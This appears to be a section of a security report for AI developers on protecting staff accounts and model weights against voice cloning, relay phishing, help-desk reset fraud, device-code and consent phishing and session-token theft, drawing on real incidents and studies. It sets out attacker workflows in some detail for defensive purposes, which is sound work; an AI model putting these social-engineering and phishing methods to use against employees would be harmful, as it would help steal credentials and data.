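A listener who calls everything fake will catch every clone, so the share of clones caught is misleading by itself. A standard measure, d′, corrects for this. If H is the share of real voices that listeners call real, and F is the share of synthetic voices they call real, then d′ = z(H) − z(F), where z converts a share into standard deviations on a normal curve. A value of 0 means that listeners can't tell the two apart. A value of 1 corresponds to about 69% correct answers from a listener with no bias toward "real" or "fake".

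| Test | Synthetic speech recognised | Real speech recognised | d′ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Müller's earlier game, 2021 | 72.9% | 72.7% | 1.2 |
| Müller and Choong, all systems | 71.2% | 64.1% | 0.9 |
| Müller and Choong, commercial systems | 61.3% | 64.1% | 0.6 |
| Barrington and colleagues | 60.8% | 67.4% | 0.7 |
| Lavan and colleagues, first clone test | 42% | 62% | 0.1 |

Lavan and colleagues published their own d′, and the other values follow from the average rates in each paper.

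In Müller and Choong's figures, listeners rejected more real voices than in 2021 and caught slightly fewer fakes, which means that the two had become harder to tell apart. Müller and Choong conclude that people have only become more distrustful of real speech and have not become worse at detecting fakes. Their figures don't quite support this, because listeners who had merely become more suspicious would have caught more fakes.

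Technical expertise helps only a little. In the listening game, people who rated themselves as IT experts had a median accuracy of 72%, compared with about 67% for everyone else. Players, who got feedback on every answer, improved from 67% in their first five rounds to 71% after fifteen and stopped improving after about twenty. Yang and colleagues gave 30 listeners about 12 minutes of labelled examples and measured almost no improvement, although recordings showed that the listeners' brains had begun to respond differently to the two kinds of speech.

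An employee's confidence is not a reliable sign that they are right, either. Ivory, McGettigan and colleagues (2026), in *Human detection of AI-generated faces and voices is not domain-general*, asked 172 people to judge faces and voices and rate their confidence. Confident answers were more often correct for faces but not for voices, and people who were good at one task were not reliably good at the other.

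Results for video vary more. Barrington and colleagues summarise earlier studies in which viewers were only slightly better than chance at telling real clips of people talking from fake ones, and another in which viewers judged political speeches correctly at least 80% of the time. Politicians are a special case, since most viewers already know how they look and speak.

These experiments could overstate or understate how well employees would detect a cloned voice on a real call. The participants who judged whether a voice was real knew that some were fake and could focus on that question, while an employee taking a call is thinking about the request. But the participants were listening to strangers, and the Wiz case suggests that close colleagues may notice more. None of the experiments measured whether a listener would then hand anything over, so they provide no equivalent of a phishing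 click rate. An AI developer should assume that a good clone will usually pass as the person it imitates, and focus on what happens after an employee believes it.

Barrington and colleagues suggest keeping a suspicious caller talking with open-ended questions, because they found that longer and unscripted clips were easier to judge. In a small follow-up with 30 listeners, median accuracy was 57% for scripted speech and 77% for unscripted speech. The evidence is provisional, and Retool's employee gave away the code even after talking long enough to become suspicious.

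### What software can detect

Automatic detectors do very well on the collections of fakes that researchers build to test them. Researchers often report the results as an AUC, the probability that the detector rates a randomly chosen fake as more suspicious than a randomly chosen genuine recording. A perfect detector scores 1 and guessing scores 0.5.

*Deepfake-Eval-2024* (Chandra, Lee and colleagues, 2025) tested detectors on 45 hours of video and 56.5 hours of audio that users of social media and a detection website had flagged as possible fakes in 2024. The AUC of freely available detectors was 50% lower for video and 48% lower for audio than on earlier benchmarks, and none scored above 0.58. Commercial detectors did better, but none reached 90% accuracy, according to *Continuously Evolving Deepfake Detection* (2026). The clips were harder than average because people tend to submit ones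 they can't judge themselves. The commercial products date from December 2024.

Later tests show the same gap. A video detector in *AuViRe* (2025) had an AUC of 0.9994 on a research benchmark and 0.755 on videos from social media. *Neural Defend Ranks #1 in Global Audio Deepfake Detection Benchmark* (2026) reports that nine of eleven downloadable audio detectors scored between 48% and 63% on a recent test, where guessing would give about 50%. That paper promotes a commercial detector, so its low figures for the free alternatives need independent confirmation.

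False alarms are a particular problem for calls. In *AUDDT* (2025), a detector that was over 90% accurate on standard datasets labelled 82% of software-enhanced real speech as fake. Video-call programs also enhance speech, so genuine colleagues could trigger such a detector. Suppose a detector were right 90% of the time for both real and fake calls, and one call in 10,000 were fake. It would raise about 1,100 false alarms for every fake it caught, and staff would soon learn to ignore its warnings.

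Most audio detectors are also designed for complete recordings, as *Audio Deepfake Detection in the Age of Advanced Text-to-Speech models* (2026) points out, and researchers have done little work on analyzing audio as it arrives during a call. A detector that gives its result after the employee has hung up can still help limit the damage, but it can't stop the employee from reading out a code during the call.

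Asking the other person on a video call to move can make a live face swap easier to detect. Firc, Drtil and colleagues (2026), in *Not All Challenges Are Equal*, recorded 108 video sessions with six volunteers, who appeared as themselves in 36 and used one of two face-swap programs in the other 72. A detector that had not been trained on either program had an AUC of 0.878 when people sat still and 0.988 when they made a series of random movements. The complete system, which also checked that people performed each movement in time, missed 2.8% of the attacks and rejected 11.1% of the genuine sessions.

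Turning or leaning the head seemed to improve detection against both programs, though the gain from this movement alone was within the margin of error. Covering part of the face made detection worse against one of them, lowering the AUC from 0.910 to 0.840. This is probably because that program was running with a setting that keeps a hand visible in front of the swapped face, but the researchers didn't test it with the setting off.

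In 2024 a Hong Kong police inspector recommended asking people to cover part of their face, and that advice may already be out of date. The error rates come from only six volunteers, so the exact figures won't carry over to a company's own calls. They are also rates for software, and a person watching a small window on a poor connection would probably miss more. Any unexpected request would still have exposed a recording like the one in the Arup case.

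### Checks that don't depend on the voice

Neither employees nor software can reliably recognise a clone, so it is safer to use checks that work however good the imitation is. The simplest is to hang up and call back on a number from the company directory. A forged caller ID doesn't help the attacker, because a call to the real number goes to the real person. Hong Kong's police advise people to confirm requests through their regular channels. Arup's employee uncovered the fraud by contacting head office, and doing so before the first transfer would probably have prevented the loss.

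The number needs to come from somewhere other than the caller or the suspicious message. The check also fails if the attacker has taken over the colleague's phone number or messaging account, so it is worth having a second way to confirm the most sensitive requests, such as asking in person.

Getting employees to make the call is harder. A police inspector quoted by The Standard said that fraudsters pose as supervisors because subordinates rarely interrupt a superior, and pretend to be in a hurry so that nobody asks for clarification. When calling back is optional, it amounts to accusing the boss of being an impostor. A company can avoid this by requiring a call-back for every request of a certain kind, such as resetting a login or changing who can access the model weights, and by having its executives insist on it.

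Check questions are quicker, and one worked at Ferrari, but they only work if the attacker can't look up the answer. Retool's caller already knew about the office and its staff, and an agent that has read an employee's mailbox could answer many questions about recent work. An agreed phrase avoids this problem as long as nobody writes it down where an intruder might find it. But once an employee has said it to an impostor, the impostor can use it on someone else.

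Two-person authorisation requires a second employee to approve a sensitive action, which protects the company even when the first employee is completely deceived. If an attacker can deceive one employee in four, and the two decide independently, both will approve the request one time in sixteen. The benefit disappears if the second person approves because the first one vouches for the request. Arup's attackers exploited that kind of trust by filling a meeting with apparent colleagues. The second approver should therefore log in separately and contact the person who supposedly made the request, rather than join the same call.

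Retool has added human approval for important actions but warns that deepfakes make this insufficient on its own. An AI developer can test whether employees follow these rules by staging calls in the voices of consenting executives and counting how many employees call back before acting. As with test emails, it should count staff with sensitive access separately, and here that group should include anyone who can reset logins.

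## Why hardware security keys stop relayed logins

An employee who believes an impostor will type whatever a fake login page asks for. If the real login page accepts passwords and codes as proof of identity, the attacker can relay them there and log in. A hardware security key is a small device that proves the user's identity by signing a challenge with a private key that never leaves the device, and this proof works only at the genuine address. In 2022, three employees of the internet company Cloudflare entered their passwords on a fake page, but the attacker couldn't log in because Cloudflare required these keys.

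### How a relay gets past codes and approvals

In relay phishing, the employee types a password into a fake login page, and the attacker enters it on the real one moments later. When the real page requires a second proof of identity, the fake page prompts the employee for it. Once the attacker relays that too, the service issues a session token to the attacker's browser.

A texted code doesn't stop a relayed login, because the employee can read it and type it into a fake page. Codes from an authenticator app have the same weakness. Both kinds of code expire, but a relay needs only seconds to use one. NIST's *Authenticator and Verifier Requirements*, part of its 2025 login guidelines, allows up to ten minutes to enter a texted code and lets an app show the same code for up to two minutes.

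Push approvals replace the code with a prompt on the employee's phone. The attacker's login attempt triggers the prompt when the employee expects one, so the employee approves it. Some companies add number matching, where the login page shows a number that the employee must enter on the phone. This helps against push bombing, in which an attacker sends prompts until a tired user accepts one. But a fake page can display the number from the real page, and CISA's *Implementing Phishing-Resistant MFA* (2022) still classes number matching as vulnerable to phishing.

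CISA ranks texted codes as the weakest form of multifactor authentication. Attackers can phish for these codes, but they can also intercept them in the telephone network or persuade a phone company to move the victim's number to another SIM card.

NIST does not count any of these methods as phishing-resistant, because the user transfers the proof by hand and nothing ties it to the connection on which the user meant to log in. It reserves the term for logins that keep valid proofs from an impostor "without relying on the vigilance of the claimant" (the person logging in). That is the right standard for an attack in which the employee suspects nothing.

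### A login with a key, step by step

Hardware security keys use WebAuthn, a web standard that all major browsers support, and a related set of specifications called FIDO2. Passkeys, which are login credentials stored on a phone, a computer or a hardware security key, work the same way and use the same kind of cryptography.

The method relies on pairs of keys. A private key can produce digital signatures, and the matching public key can check them but can't produce them. When an employee registers with a site, the device creates a new pair for that site's domain. It keeps the private key and gives the site the public one, which the site saves with the employee's account. Every later login goes through five steps:

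1. The site sends the browser a random challenge. NIST requires at least 64 bits, or about 18 billion billion possible values, so that an old answer is useless for a new login.
2. The site also names the domain for which it wants a signature. The browser compares that domain with the address of the page it is showing and stops if the page doesn't belong to it.
3. The browser writes a record that contains the challenge and the page's origin, which is the first part of its web address. The employee doesn't type this record and can't change it.
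4. The device finds the private key it created for that domain, waits for the employee to touch it and sometimes to enter a PIN, and signs.
5. The site checks the signature with the saved public key. It also checks that the challenge is the one it just sent and that the origin is its own.

Leaving out some bookkeeping, the signature is

σ = Sign(k, H(domain) ‖ H(challenge, origin)),

where k is the private key, H is a function that reduces data to a short fingerprint, and ‖ joins two pieces of data. If anyone changes one character of the origin, the fingerprint changes and the signature no longer passes the check.

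The employee contributes only the touch and the PIN, which are no use to someone who doesn't have the device.

### The same login through a fake site

Suppose an AI developer's staff log in at login.ailab.example, and an attacker owns ailab-login.example. An employee gets a call in the perfectly cloned voice of the head of security and follows a link to the attacker's site without suspicion. The attacker's server opens the real login page, receives a challenge and forwards it to the employee's browser through the fake page.

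The fake page now requests a signature for the domain ailab.example. The browser refuses at step 2 because it is showing ailab-login.example, a different domain despite the similar name. The request never reaches the employee's key.

The attacker could request a signature for ailab-login.example instead. The browser would allow that because the page belongs to that domain, but the employee's device has no private key for it, so the login stops at step 4.

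Even if the attacker has talked the employee into registering the device with the fake site beforehand, the device signs with a different private key, and the signed record contains the fake origin. The real site rejects the record at step 5, and the attacker can't correct the origin without invalidating the signature.

The origin check also matters when an attacker controls a neglected page on the company's own domain, such as old-demo.ailab.example. The browser lets any page under ailab.example request a signature for that domain, so steps 2 to 4 would succeed. The login page then has to check the origin and reject the login, and a carelessly built one might not.

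A more convincing message or cloned voice doesn't help an attacker pass any of these checks, and a more capable AI agent doesn't either, unless it can forge digital signatures. The employee could still mail the security key and its PIN to the attacker, but an AI agent would need someone to receive the parcel, and the request would be hard to explain to the employee.

### Twilio and Cloudflare in 2022

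In the summer of 2022, the same attackers apparently tried a relay on two companies, with different results. One was Twilio, whose software other businesses use to send texts and make calls. In mid-July, people posing as Twilio's IT staff sent current and former employees hundreds of texts linking to copies of its login page. Some employees entered their credentials, which the attackers used to open internal administration tools.

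Twilio's *Incident Report* (2022) counts 209 affected customers out of more than 270,000. The attackers also added their own devices to the accounts of 93 users of Authy, Twilio's authenticator app. Okta used Twilio to deliver some of its customers' texted login codes, and Okta's *Detecting Scatter Swine* reports that the intruders accessed data relevant to Okta. A company that uses texted codes therefore also relies on the staff of the firm that delivers them.

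On 20 July, at least 76 Cloudflare employees received similar text messages in less than a minute. The attacker had registered the fake page's web address less than 40 minutes earlier, too recently for Cloudflare's monitoring to catch it. According to Cloudflare (2022), the page forwarded each password to the attacker immediately, then prompted the employee for a code from an authenticator app.

Three Cloudflare employees entered their passwords. They had no codes to give, because the company required a hardware security key for every application. Its login records show that the attacker tried the correct passwords but could not get past the security key requirement.

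Three of the 76 recipients at Cloudflare fell for the attack, or about 4% (95% confidence interval roughly 1% to 11%). The phishing experiments and the follow-up study of real campaigns suggested that 0.8% to 1.8% of recipients would lose a credential. Cloudflare's count is small, but it comes from a real attack on a technology company and gives AI developers no reason to think technical staff are harder to deceive.

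Cloudflare's security team also responded very quickly. Employees began reporting the texts within a minute, the team confirmed a block on the fake site two minutes later, and it warned all staff at 22:58, eight minutes after the first reports. It finished resetting the three passwords at 23:37. An attacker who needed only a relayed code could have logged in before the warning went out.

Cloudflare's records of failed logins are stronger evidence than the contrast between Cloudflare and Twilio, because they show the key stopping an attacker who already had the right password. Twilio doesn't say which second factor its staff used at the time, though independent researchers it cites found that the wider campaign collected one-time codes as well as passwords. Twilio also concluded that security keys protect against these attacks, and gave FIDO2 keys to all its employees.

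### Google's experience and current official advice

In early 2017, Google began requiring employees to use hardware security keys instead of codes from its authenticator app. In July 2018 the company, which had more than 85,000 employees, told the security news site KrebsOnSecurity (2018) that there had been "no reported or confirmed account takeovers" since then.

If Google would have noticed every takeover, its count of zero takeovers in about a year and a half implies, with 95% confidence, a rate below roughly one per 40,000 employees a year. That is a strong assumption, and Google gave no figure for the years before it required keys. The count also reflects only the attacks that happened to reach Google in that period. An attacker who knew about the keys and wanted one particular account would have looked for a way around them.

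Both pieces of evidence are now several years old, but official advice has moved further in the same direction. Temoshok, Lefkovitz and colleagues (2025), in *Digital Identity Guidelines*, set out three levels of login for NIST. NIST's *Authentication Assurance Levels* gives the requirements for each:

- **Level 1** does not require a phishing-resistant login.
- **Level 2** requires the service to offer a phishing-resistant login, but it may accept other methods too. Federal agencies must go further and make their staff, contractors and partners use one.
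- **Level 3** requires a phishing-resistant login with a private key that can't leave its hardware. The employee must also log in again at least every 12 hours.

In January 2026 the FBI advised organisations to replace older login methods, such as texted codes, with FIDO2 security keys or passkeys that stay on one device, according to a summary in Alston & Bird's *FBI Launches Operation Winter SHIELD in Effort to Advance Cyber Resilience*. In *CISO Memo 26-05* (2026), CMS, the US agency that runs Medicare, extends its phishing-resistant logins from government identity cards to hardware tokens.

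### Passkeys that synchronise

Many people keep their passkeys in a cloud account, such as Apple's or Google's, which copies them to all their devices. A synced passkey still stops relayed logins because it works only for the domain it was created for, as NIST's *Syncable Authenticators* explains. But syncing lets the private key leave the device, which gives an attacker other ways to get it.

| Location of the private key | Relay through a fake site | What a deceived employee could still hand over | NIST's highest level |
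|---|---|---|---|
| Hardware security key | Fails | The device and its PIN | Can qualify |
| Security chip in one phone or computer | Fails | The device and its PIN | Can qualify |
| Cloud account | Fails | A shared copy, or access to the cloud account | Excluded |

If an employee's personal cloud account stores their work passkey, an attacker can try to phish that account instead. The personal account may accept a texted code even if the company's systems don't. Retool's attacker benefited similarly, because the employee's Google account held copies of other login codes.

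NIST suggests encrypting the stored keys with a secret that the cloud provider doesn't know, so that access to the account isn't enough to get the keys. An employee who fully believes the attacker might give away that secret too. Some services also let users share a passkey with another person. Some of these require the two devices to be close together, but others are less strict.

An employer can limit these risks by managing the devices and cloud accounts where its staff keep passkeys, or by refusing synchronised passkeys. Each WebAuthn login includes a flag that shows whether the private key can be copied to another device, and many hardware keys can supply a signed statement of their make and model. An AI developer has little reason to accept passkeys that can be copied for the few accounts that could help someone reach the model weights.

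An employee can use a passkey on a phone to log in on a nearby computer by scanning a QR code, so a fake page could show the employee a QR code from the attacker's own login attempt. In July 2025 the security company Expel corrected its claim that attackers had beaten passkeys in this way. Biometric Update's *FIDO gets an apology and endorsement for spider infestation prevention reiterated* reports that the attacker got past the password but failed every later check and never gained access. NIST's rules address this attack by requiring a short-range wireless signal between the phone and the computer, which a distant attacker can't provide.

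### When the protection holds

Keys stop relayed logins only if every login requires one. Older systems are a common gap because some accept only a password. *The security implementation gap* (Microsoft, 2026) describes a setting for Microsoft customers that blocks older login routes and requires administrators to use phishing-resistant methods.

Sending all logins through one central system helps an organization switch to FIDO logins. The US Department of Agriculture did this for more than 600 applications, according to CISA's *Phishing-Resistant Multi-Factor Authentication (MFA) Success Story*. About 40,000 of its people have registered for FIDO logins, including seasonal workers who can't get the standard identity card. The department also tested security keys for laboratory staff, whose cards would not survive decontamination. An AI developer with a few thousand employees and newer systems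 should find the switch easier.

The login page must also offer no weaker alternative. Many services let a user who has registered a key choose "try another way" and enter a code instead. A relay site can ask for that code without prompting for the key. NIST's second level permits this fallback, so a developer could comply with it and remain open to relay phishing. The process for replacing a lost key can create the same weakness.

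The browser and the computer must also be trustworthy. The browser writes the origin into the record that the key signs, so malicious software that controls the browser could falsify the origin, or steal the session after the employee logs in. The attackers who targeted Cloudflare seem to have planned for this, since their page would have started a download of remote-access software after an employee entered the code. No employee got that far, so the attack didn't test Cloudflare's claim that its security software would have blocked the installation.

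WebAuthn also depends on the certificates that browsers use to confirm a site's identity. NIST considers some smart-card logins more secure because they tie the employee's proof of identity to the individual connection. These logins would resist even an attacker with a false certificate for the site's real address. That attacker would also have to redirect the employee's traffic, so this is a smaller concern than an overlooked password login.

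An AI developer can test this protection by staging a relay against volunteers, telling them to do everything the fake page asks, and counting the working sessions the testers obtain. Because the volunteers comply, the result doesn't depend on how persuasive an attacker is. The test should include every account that could help an attacker reach the model weights and every way of logging in to it. The count should be zero. If the testers obtain even one working session, the developer needs to close the route they used.

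### What AI developers have said about their own staff

In 2018, a Google spokesperson said that security keys formed the basis of all account access at the company, although how often staff had to use them depended on the application and the risk. This is direct evidence that an AI developer required keys for its own employees, but the statement predates the creation of Google DeepMind in 2023 and doesn't cover synchronised passkeys or logins to the systems that now hold model weights. Microsoft also trains AI models, but its 2026 advice is about customers' settings, so it doesn't show what Microsoft requires of its own staff.

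Google's policy is not evidence of what OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta or xAI require. A developer that says it "uses multi-factor authentication" could be using any of the methods that a relay defeats. An assessor needs to know whether the developer requires security keys or only offers them, whether contractors follow the same rule, and which accounts have exceptions.

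## Where hardware keys do not protect

A developer that requires a hardware security key for every login still has to replace lost keys, issue keys to new staff and let employees connect apps and devices to their accounts. An attacker can abuse any of these procedures without forging the key's cryptographic signature. In 2026, one criminal group used the move to safer logins as a pretext, phoning employees, claiming to be from the IT department and offering to help them set up a passkey.

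### The passkey calls of 2026

Google calls this group UNC6671, a label for activity it has not tied to a known organisation. *Welcome to BlackFile* (Larsen, McLellan and colleagues, 2026) reports that the group appeared early that year under the name BlackFile and targeted dozens of organisations in North America, Australia and the UK in its first months.

The callers often ring an employee's personal mobile phone, which the company's security tools don't cover. They say everyone has to move to passkeys or update their multi-factor login, and direct the employee to a web address that contains the company's name and a word such as "passkey". An employee who believes this story assumes that any security alert during the call is part of the set-up.

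The fake page relays the login, and the employee supplies any code or push approval, thinking it is part of the set-up. The attackers immediately register their own device in the account's security settings. They then copy files from SharePoint, OneDrive and other connected services, and demand money not to publish them. In one case a script copied more than a million files.

BlackFile announced in May that it was shutting down "under this name". Google reported on 6 August that the calls had continued under four new names (Redact, Pink, Helix and Falcon). Google believes one group is behind all of them, but it doesn't rule out former partners who split off or separate groups renting the same phishing service, according to SecurityWeek's *Vishing Extortion Group UNC6671 Rebrands After Making Millions*. BlackFile took more than $10 million in Bitcoin between January and May. It usually first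 demanded $1 million to $3 million, and SiliconANGLE (2026) reports that about half the negotiations Google followed ended near $750,000.

UNC6671 changed its targets every month or two. SC Media's *Vishing group UNC6671 now focuses on extorting M&A firms* lists manufacturing, property, healthcare and insurance companies in April and May, then technology, transport and hospitality companies in June. By August the group had moved to investment and professional services firms, whose files on deals and lawsuits are worth more to an extortionist.

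Reuters traced the web addresses that the attackers had set up and found some apparently meant for Blackstone, Bridgewater, KKR, Moody's and other financial companies. Biometric Update's *Wall Street vishing attacks expose voice as a weak link* puts the total at more than 200 companies in roughly five weeks. That total counts companies for which the attackers prepared web addresses, and nobody has published how many of them received a call or lost data. Preparing an address takes little effort, since the group can reuse one domain for many companies by putting each company's name in front of it.

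On 5 August Bloomberg reported attempts on the investment firms Point72, Citadel, Millennium and Two Sigma. According to SiliconANGLE, Two Sigma said its security team had "responded quickly to an attempted vishing campaign" and that its systems and data were unaffected. Point72 told investors it had seen no early sign that client information was taken, though Biometric Update reports the firm as saying outright that no customer information had been stolen. Citadel declined to comment on whether attackers had breached its systems. At least one major asset manager confirmed a breach in a filing with a state regulator, according to the law firm Goodwin's *hackers are calling the vishing campaign targeting financial institutions* (2026).

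None of these statements mentions the login methods the firms used, so they don't show that security keys made the attempts fail. Google says the group exploited no flaw in any product, and it recommends security keys or passkeys as a defence. A company that accepted only keys would have stopped the relayed login.

### Whether the callers used cloned voices

Google's accounts of the calls to hedge funds don't support the claim that the attackers used AI voices. Larsen and colleagues write that callers hired by the group typically made the calls, and they don't mention synthetic speech. Biometric Update also notes that Google has not said its investigators confirmed any cloned voices. But the research firm Gartner described the calls as AI-powered voice phishing, and other reports said the attackers used AI voices or could have.

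Google's account is the better evidence, because its analysts worked from actual intrusions. It doesn't rule out that some callers used cloned voices, but a clone would have added little, since an employee at a large firm may never have spoken to the help desk staff. The callers gained trust in other ways, sometimes by making the help desk's real number appear on the employee's phone.

We can therefore learn little from these calls about how well voice cloning works. An AI agent making such calls would need a believable voice, quick answers and some knowledge of how the company's IT department operates, but it would not have to imitate anyone in particular.

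### Help-desk resets and account recovery

Every company needs a way to let employees back into their accounts after they lose a key. If the help desk can do this over the phone, an attacker can pose as the employee and ask for a reset. Even a strong key offers no protection once the help desk removes it from the account.

The British retailer Marks & Spencer suffered one of the costliest known attacks that began with impersonation. The company expected to lose about £300 million in operating profit. Its chairman, Archie Norman, told a committee of MPs in July 2025 that the attackers had got in three months earlier, in April, by posing as a particular person and giving that person's details, and that a third party was involved. Press reports said the attackers had deceived an IT help desk, but Norman did not confirm this.

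Attackers also target support staff directly. *Tracking the Raccoon* (Larsen) describes a group called UNC6783 that contacts support workers by live chat and sends them to fake Okta login pages. The group mostly targets outsourcing firms that work for the companies it wants to rob, and Google knows of several dozen such companies. A support worker who can reset other people's logins therefore needs at least as much protection as the most sensitive of those accounts, even if the worker is a contractor in another country.

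Some resets are fully automated. An application outside the company's central login may email the employee a reset link, which anyone with access to the mailbox can use. SecurityWeek reports that UNC6671 used hijacked mailboxes this way and then deleted the confirmation messages.

A fraudulent reset typically appears in the logs as a help-desk worker removing a login method, soon followed by a new device and a login from a network the employee has never used. The security team can check each reset against a support ticket and ask the employee about it. It should not ask by email, since the attacker may be reading the employee's messages.

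The defense is to verify the caller through a separate channel, with no exceptions. Seemant Sehgal, who runs the security company BreachLock, told SC Media that the companies attackers get into are those whose verification step "had a loophole a caller could talk their way through". An AI developer can refuse remote resets for the few employees whose accounts could lead to model weights, and replace their keys only in person with a second employee's approval.

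Spare keys make such a strict rule practical. Suppose 5% of a company's 3,000 employees lose a key each year. If each employee has only one key, the help desk will handle 150 resets a year, or about three a week, and will want a quick routine for them. If everyone also keeps a registered spare in a separate place and loses it independently at the same rate, only seven or eight people a year will lose both.

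### Adding a key or device

An attacker who briefly gets into an account can keep access by registering their own login device, which the system then treats as the employee's. Changing the password or ending the stolen session doesn't remove the device.

The Hacker News' *Mandiant Finds ShinyHunters-Style Vishing Attacks Stealing MFA to Breach SaaS Platforms* (2026) reports that in January, callers posed as IT staff and told employees to update their multi-factor authentication settings on a website that collected their passwords and codes. The attackers, whom Google tracks as UNC6661, used these to register their own device, then took data from company cloud services. In at least one case, they also used hijacked email accounts to phish contacts at cryptocurrency companies and then deleted the messages.

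At a company that accepts only keys, an attacker would need another way into the account, such as a help-desk reset or a stolen session. New employees are an exception because they don't have a key yet. If the company lets them register their first key with a temporary password, anyone who tricks them into revealing it can register the attacker's own key instead.

Larsen and colleagues advise security teams to look for new login methods added right after a failed or abandoned login challenge. They also suggest alerts for logins that come from commercial VPNs or hosting companies and don't fit the employee's usual location. Speed matters because UNC6671 registers its device immediately, often before anyone has noticed the call.

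A company can close this gap by setting its login system to require a touch of an existing key before adding a new one, and to accept new keys only from company-managed computers. It can register each employee's first key itself and hand it over in person. It could then tell all staff that IT never sets up keys or passkeys by phone, which would make a call like UNC6671's easy to recognise.

### Weaker logins left switched on

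A company may give every employee a key but still accept a texted code when someone can't use theirs, and an attacker can use a fake page to collect that code. A less obvious fallback is the app-specific password, which some services offer for older programs that can't handle a second login step. The user creates it in the account settings and pastes it into the program, which can then open the account with that password alone.

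*What's in an ASP?* (Roncone and Shields, 2025) describes how attackers persuaded prominent academics and critics of Russia to create app-specific passwords and hand them over. A security key does not protect against this. The key works as intended when the target logs in to the genuine site, but the password the target then creates works without it.

After Google exposed the attackers in June 2025, they continued, using new names for the passwords they asked people to create. More than a year later, Google Threat Intelligence Group's *Distinct Clusters Target Individuals of Interest to Russia* (2026) still listed app-specific passwords among the methods of several Russian groups. The targets were individuals with no IT department to switch the feature off, so these cases show that people will hand over such a password, but not that the trick would work at a well-run company.

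A security team can search its logs for new app-specific passwords and for logins by a weaker method from people who own a hardware key. The second search is worth running before any attack because it shows which employees still depend on weaker methods and why. The developer can then fix those cases and remove the weaker methods.

Applications outside the central login need the same treatment. If an old data-labelling tool accepts a password and holds access keys for other systems, an attacker who phishes that password could reach those systems too.

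### Approving a stranger's login on the genuine site

Smart televisions and other devices without a proper keyboard often display a short code when someone logs in. The user opens the service's website on a phone or computer, enters the code and approves the login. The service then sends a session token to the television.

In device-code phishing, the attacker starts a device-code login and gives the code to an employee. The employee enters it on the genuine website and logs in, and the service sends the token to the attacker. A hardware security key can't prevent this, because the employee is logging in to the genuine site and is mistaken only about whose device is being logged in.

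The security company Push Security detected a campaign of this kind in late October 2026. Its findings became public on 5 November, according to Origo's *Ingyenes ChatGPT Pro előfizetéssel verik át az embereket a csalók* (2026). The attackers built websites for fake events, including an OpenAI livestream, a private SpaceX briefing and an Anthropic talk at an Amazon conference. They promised visitors three months of ChatGPT Pro or a SpaceX share for signing in with a Microsoft or Google work account.

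According to TechRadar's *Hackers use fake OpenAI, SpaceX, and Anthropic event invites*, people who chose Microsoft then received a device code to enter on Microsoft's real page, and their approval gave the attackers a token. The site then sent them to a fake Microsoft login page, which tried to capture their password and session as well. People who chose Google went to a relay page. The attackers rented both tools from criminal services, Kali365 for the device codes and VoidProxy for the relay.

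An employee who could log in only with a security key would have been safe on the Google route, because the relay page has the wrong domain. On the Microsoft route, the fake login page would have failed for the same reason, but the attackers would already have had a token from the device code. Push doesn't know how the links reached people. The reports don't give the number of victims or say that anyone at OpenAI or Anthropic was targeted.

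Device codes expire, which used to limit these attacks. Microsoft describes a large campaign that got around the usual 15-minute limit by generating codes automatically as they were needed. If an email contains a code that is valid for 15 minutes, and the recipient is equally likely to open it at any point in an eight-hour working day, the code will still work about 3% of the time. A code that a website generates when the recipient arrives will nearly always work.

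Consent phishing also uses a genuine approval page. Many apps ask for access to a user's email or files through a button such as "Sign in with Google", and the service gives the app a token if the user agrees. CERT-EU, which handles cybersecurity for the EU institutions, summarised a case that Google reported in August 2026. UNC7005, a suspected Russia-linked group, sent people in the European defence industry to websites that imitated a Finnish organisation. The sign-in button led to Google's real login page, and after the login the attackers' cloud project collected the tokens.

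Both kinds of approval leave records. The login system can show that a token came from a device code, and a single such event is reason enough to call an employee who has never used one before. For app consent, the warning sign is a new app that has broad permissions and few or no users among the employee's colleagues. When the security team finds a malicious approval, it has to revoke the token, because changing the employee's password may not end the attacker's access.

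Most companies can block device codes except on a list of meeting-room screens and similar equipment. An AI developer may find this harder, because engineers sometimes use device codes to log in from remote machines that have no browser. Those engineers could be the people with access to valuable systems, so they need another login method before the company blocks device codes. The company can also let employees approve only apps that an administrator has already reviewed. It can issue tokens only to computers it manages, which would stop an attacker's machine from using an approval that an employee gave by mistake.

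### Session tokens from an infected computer

Malicious software on an employee's computer can wait for a normal login and copy the session token, so it doesn't matter how strong the login was.

In early 2026, attackers used search advertisements and fake installation pages for Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, to infect Macs with AMOS, a program that steals stored secrets. VPN Central's *Microsoft device-code phishing and fake Claude Code ads* describes the campaign as an attack on business and developer accounts. Like the fake DeepSeek installer, such pages could fool an AI developer's own engineers. Malicious software packages are a related danger, and some have reached OpenAI.

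An attacker can also get malware onto a company computer by deceiving an employee. *Snow Flurries* (Glab, Ahmed and colleagues, 2026) describes a group, UNC6692, that posed as the IT help desk and persuaded an employee to accept a Microsoft Teams chat invitation. The group then installed its own malware and moved deep into the company's network. This is a serious problem for a defence based on keys, because a false story that fails to produce a login may still persuade someone to run a program.

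UNC6671's thefts show what a stolen session looks like in the logs. The group captured session cookies through relay pages, but these cookies work the same way as those taken from an infected computer. Larsen and colleagues found log records that listed Microsoft Office as the source of a session in one field and a scripting tool in another. The connections came from VPNs and hosting companies, and the scripts opened files faster than a person could read them. Microsoft's system often logged these files as "accessed" rather than "downloaded", so a security team that watched only for downloads could miss the theft.

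HEAL Security recommends watching the infected computer for programs that open the Mac's password store or read many credential files at once. It also advises companies to block unsigned scripts run from a terminal. Engineers routinely run scripts, so an AI developer would probably need a separate, more restricted computer for work that involves model weights.

Shorter sessions limit the damage from a stolen login token. NIST's highest login level allows sessions of up to 12 hours. If a thief copies a token at a random moment in a 12-hour session and can't renew it, the token has six hours left on average, which is plenty of time to read documents or look for other credentials. Tying the token to a secret in the computer's security chip is a stronger measure, because a copy won't work on another computer.

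Even with a hardware key, a malicious program on an employee's computer can send requests while the employee is logged in. For the most sensitive actions, the developer can require a new touch of the key, which the program can't supply. But the program could wait until the employee expects to touch the key and send its own request then, so a second person's approval is still useful.

### Testing the gaps

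An attacker needs only one of these gaps. If an attack through gap i succeeds with probability qᵢ, independently of the others, the chance that at least one works is 1 − (1 − q₁)(1 − q₂)…(1 − qₙ). With five gaps and a hypothetical 5% chance at each, the attacker has a 23% chance of getting in. Closing one gap completely only lowers this to 19%, so a developer gains little from perfecting its help desk's defenses while device codes stay open to everyone.

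Some of these controls are settings, which work the same way every time, so one attempt for each type of account and each application is usually enough to test them. Others depend on people, and a help-desk worker who refuses one caller may give in to the next. If testers make 20 calls and get no resets, the true success rate could still be as high as 14% (the upper limit of a one-sided 95% confidence interval). They would need 59 calls without a reset to show that it is below 5%. Few companies will make that many, which is another reason to take the decision away from the help desk for the most important accounts.

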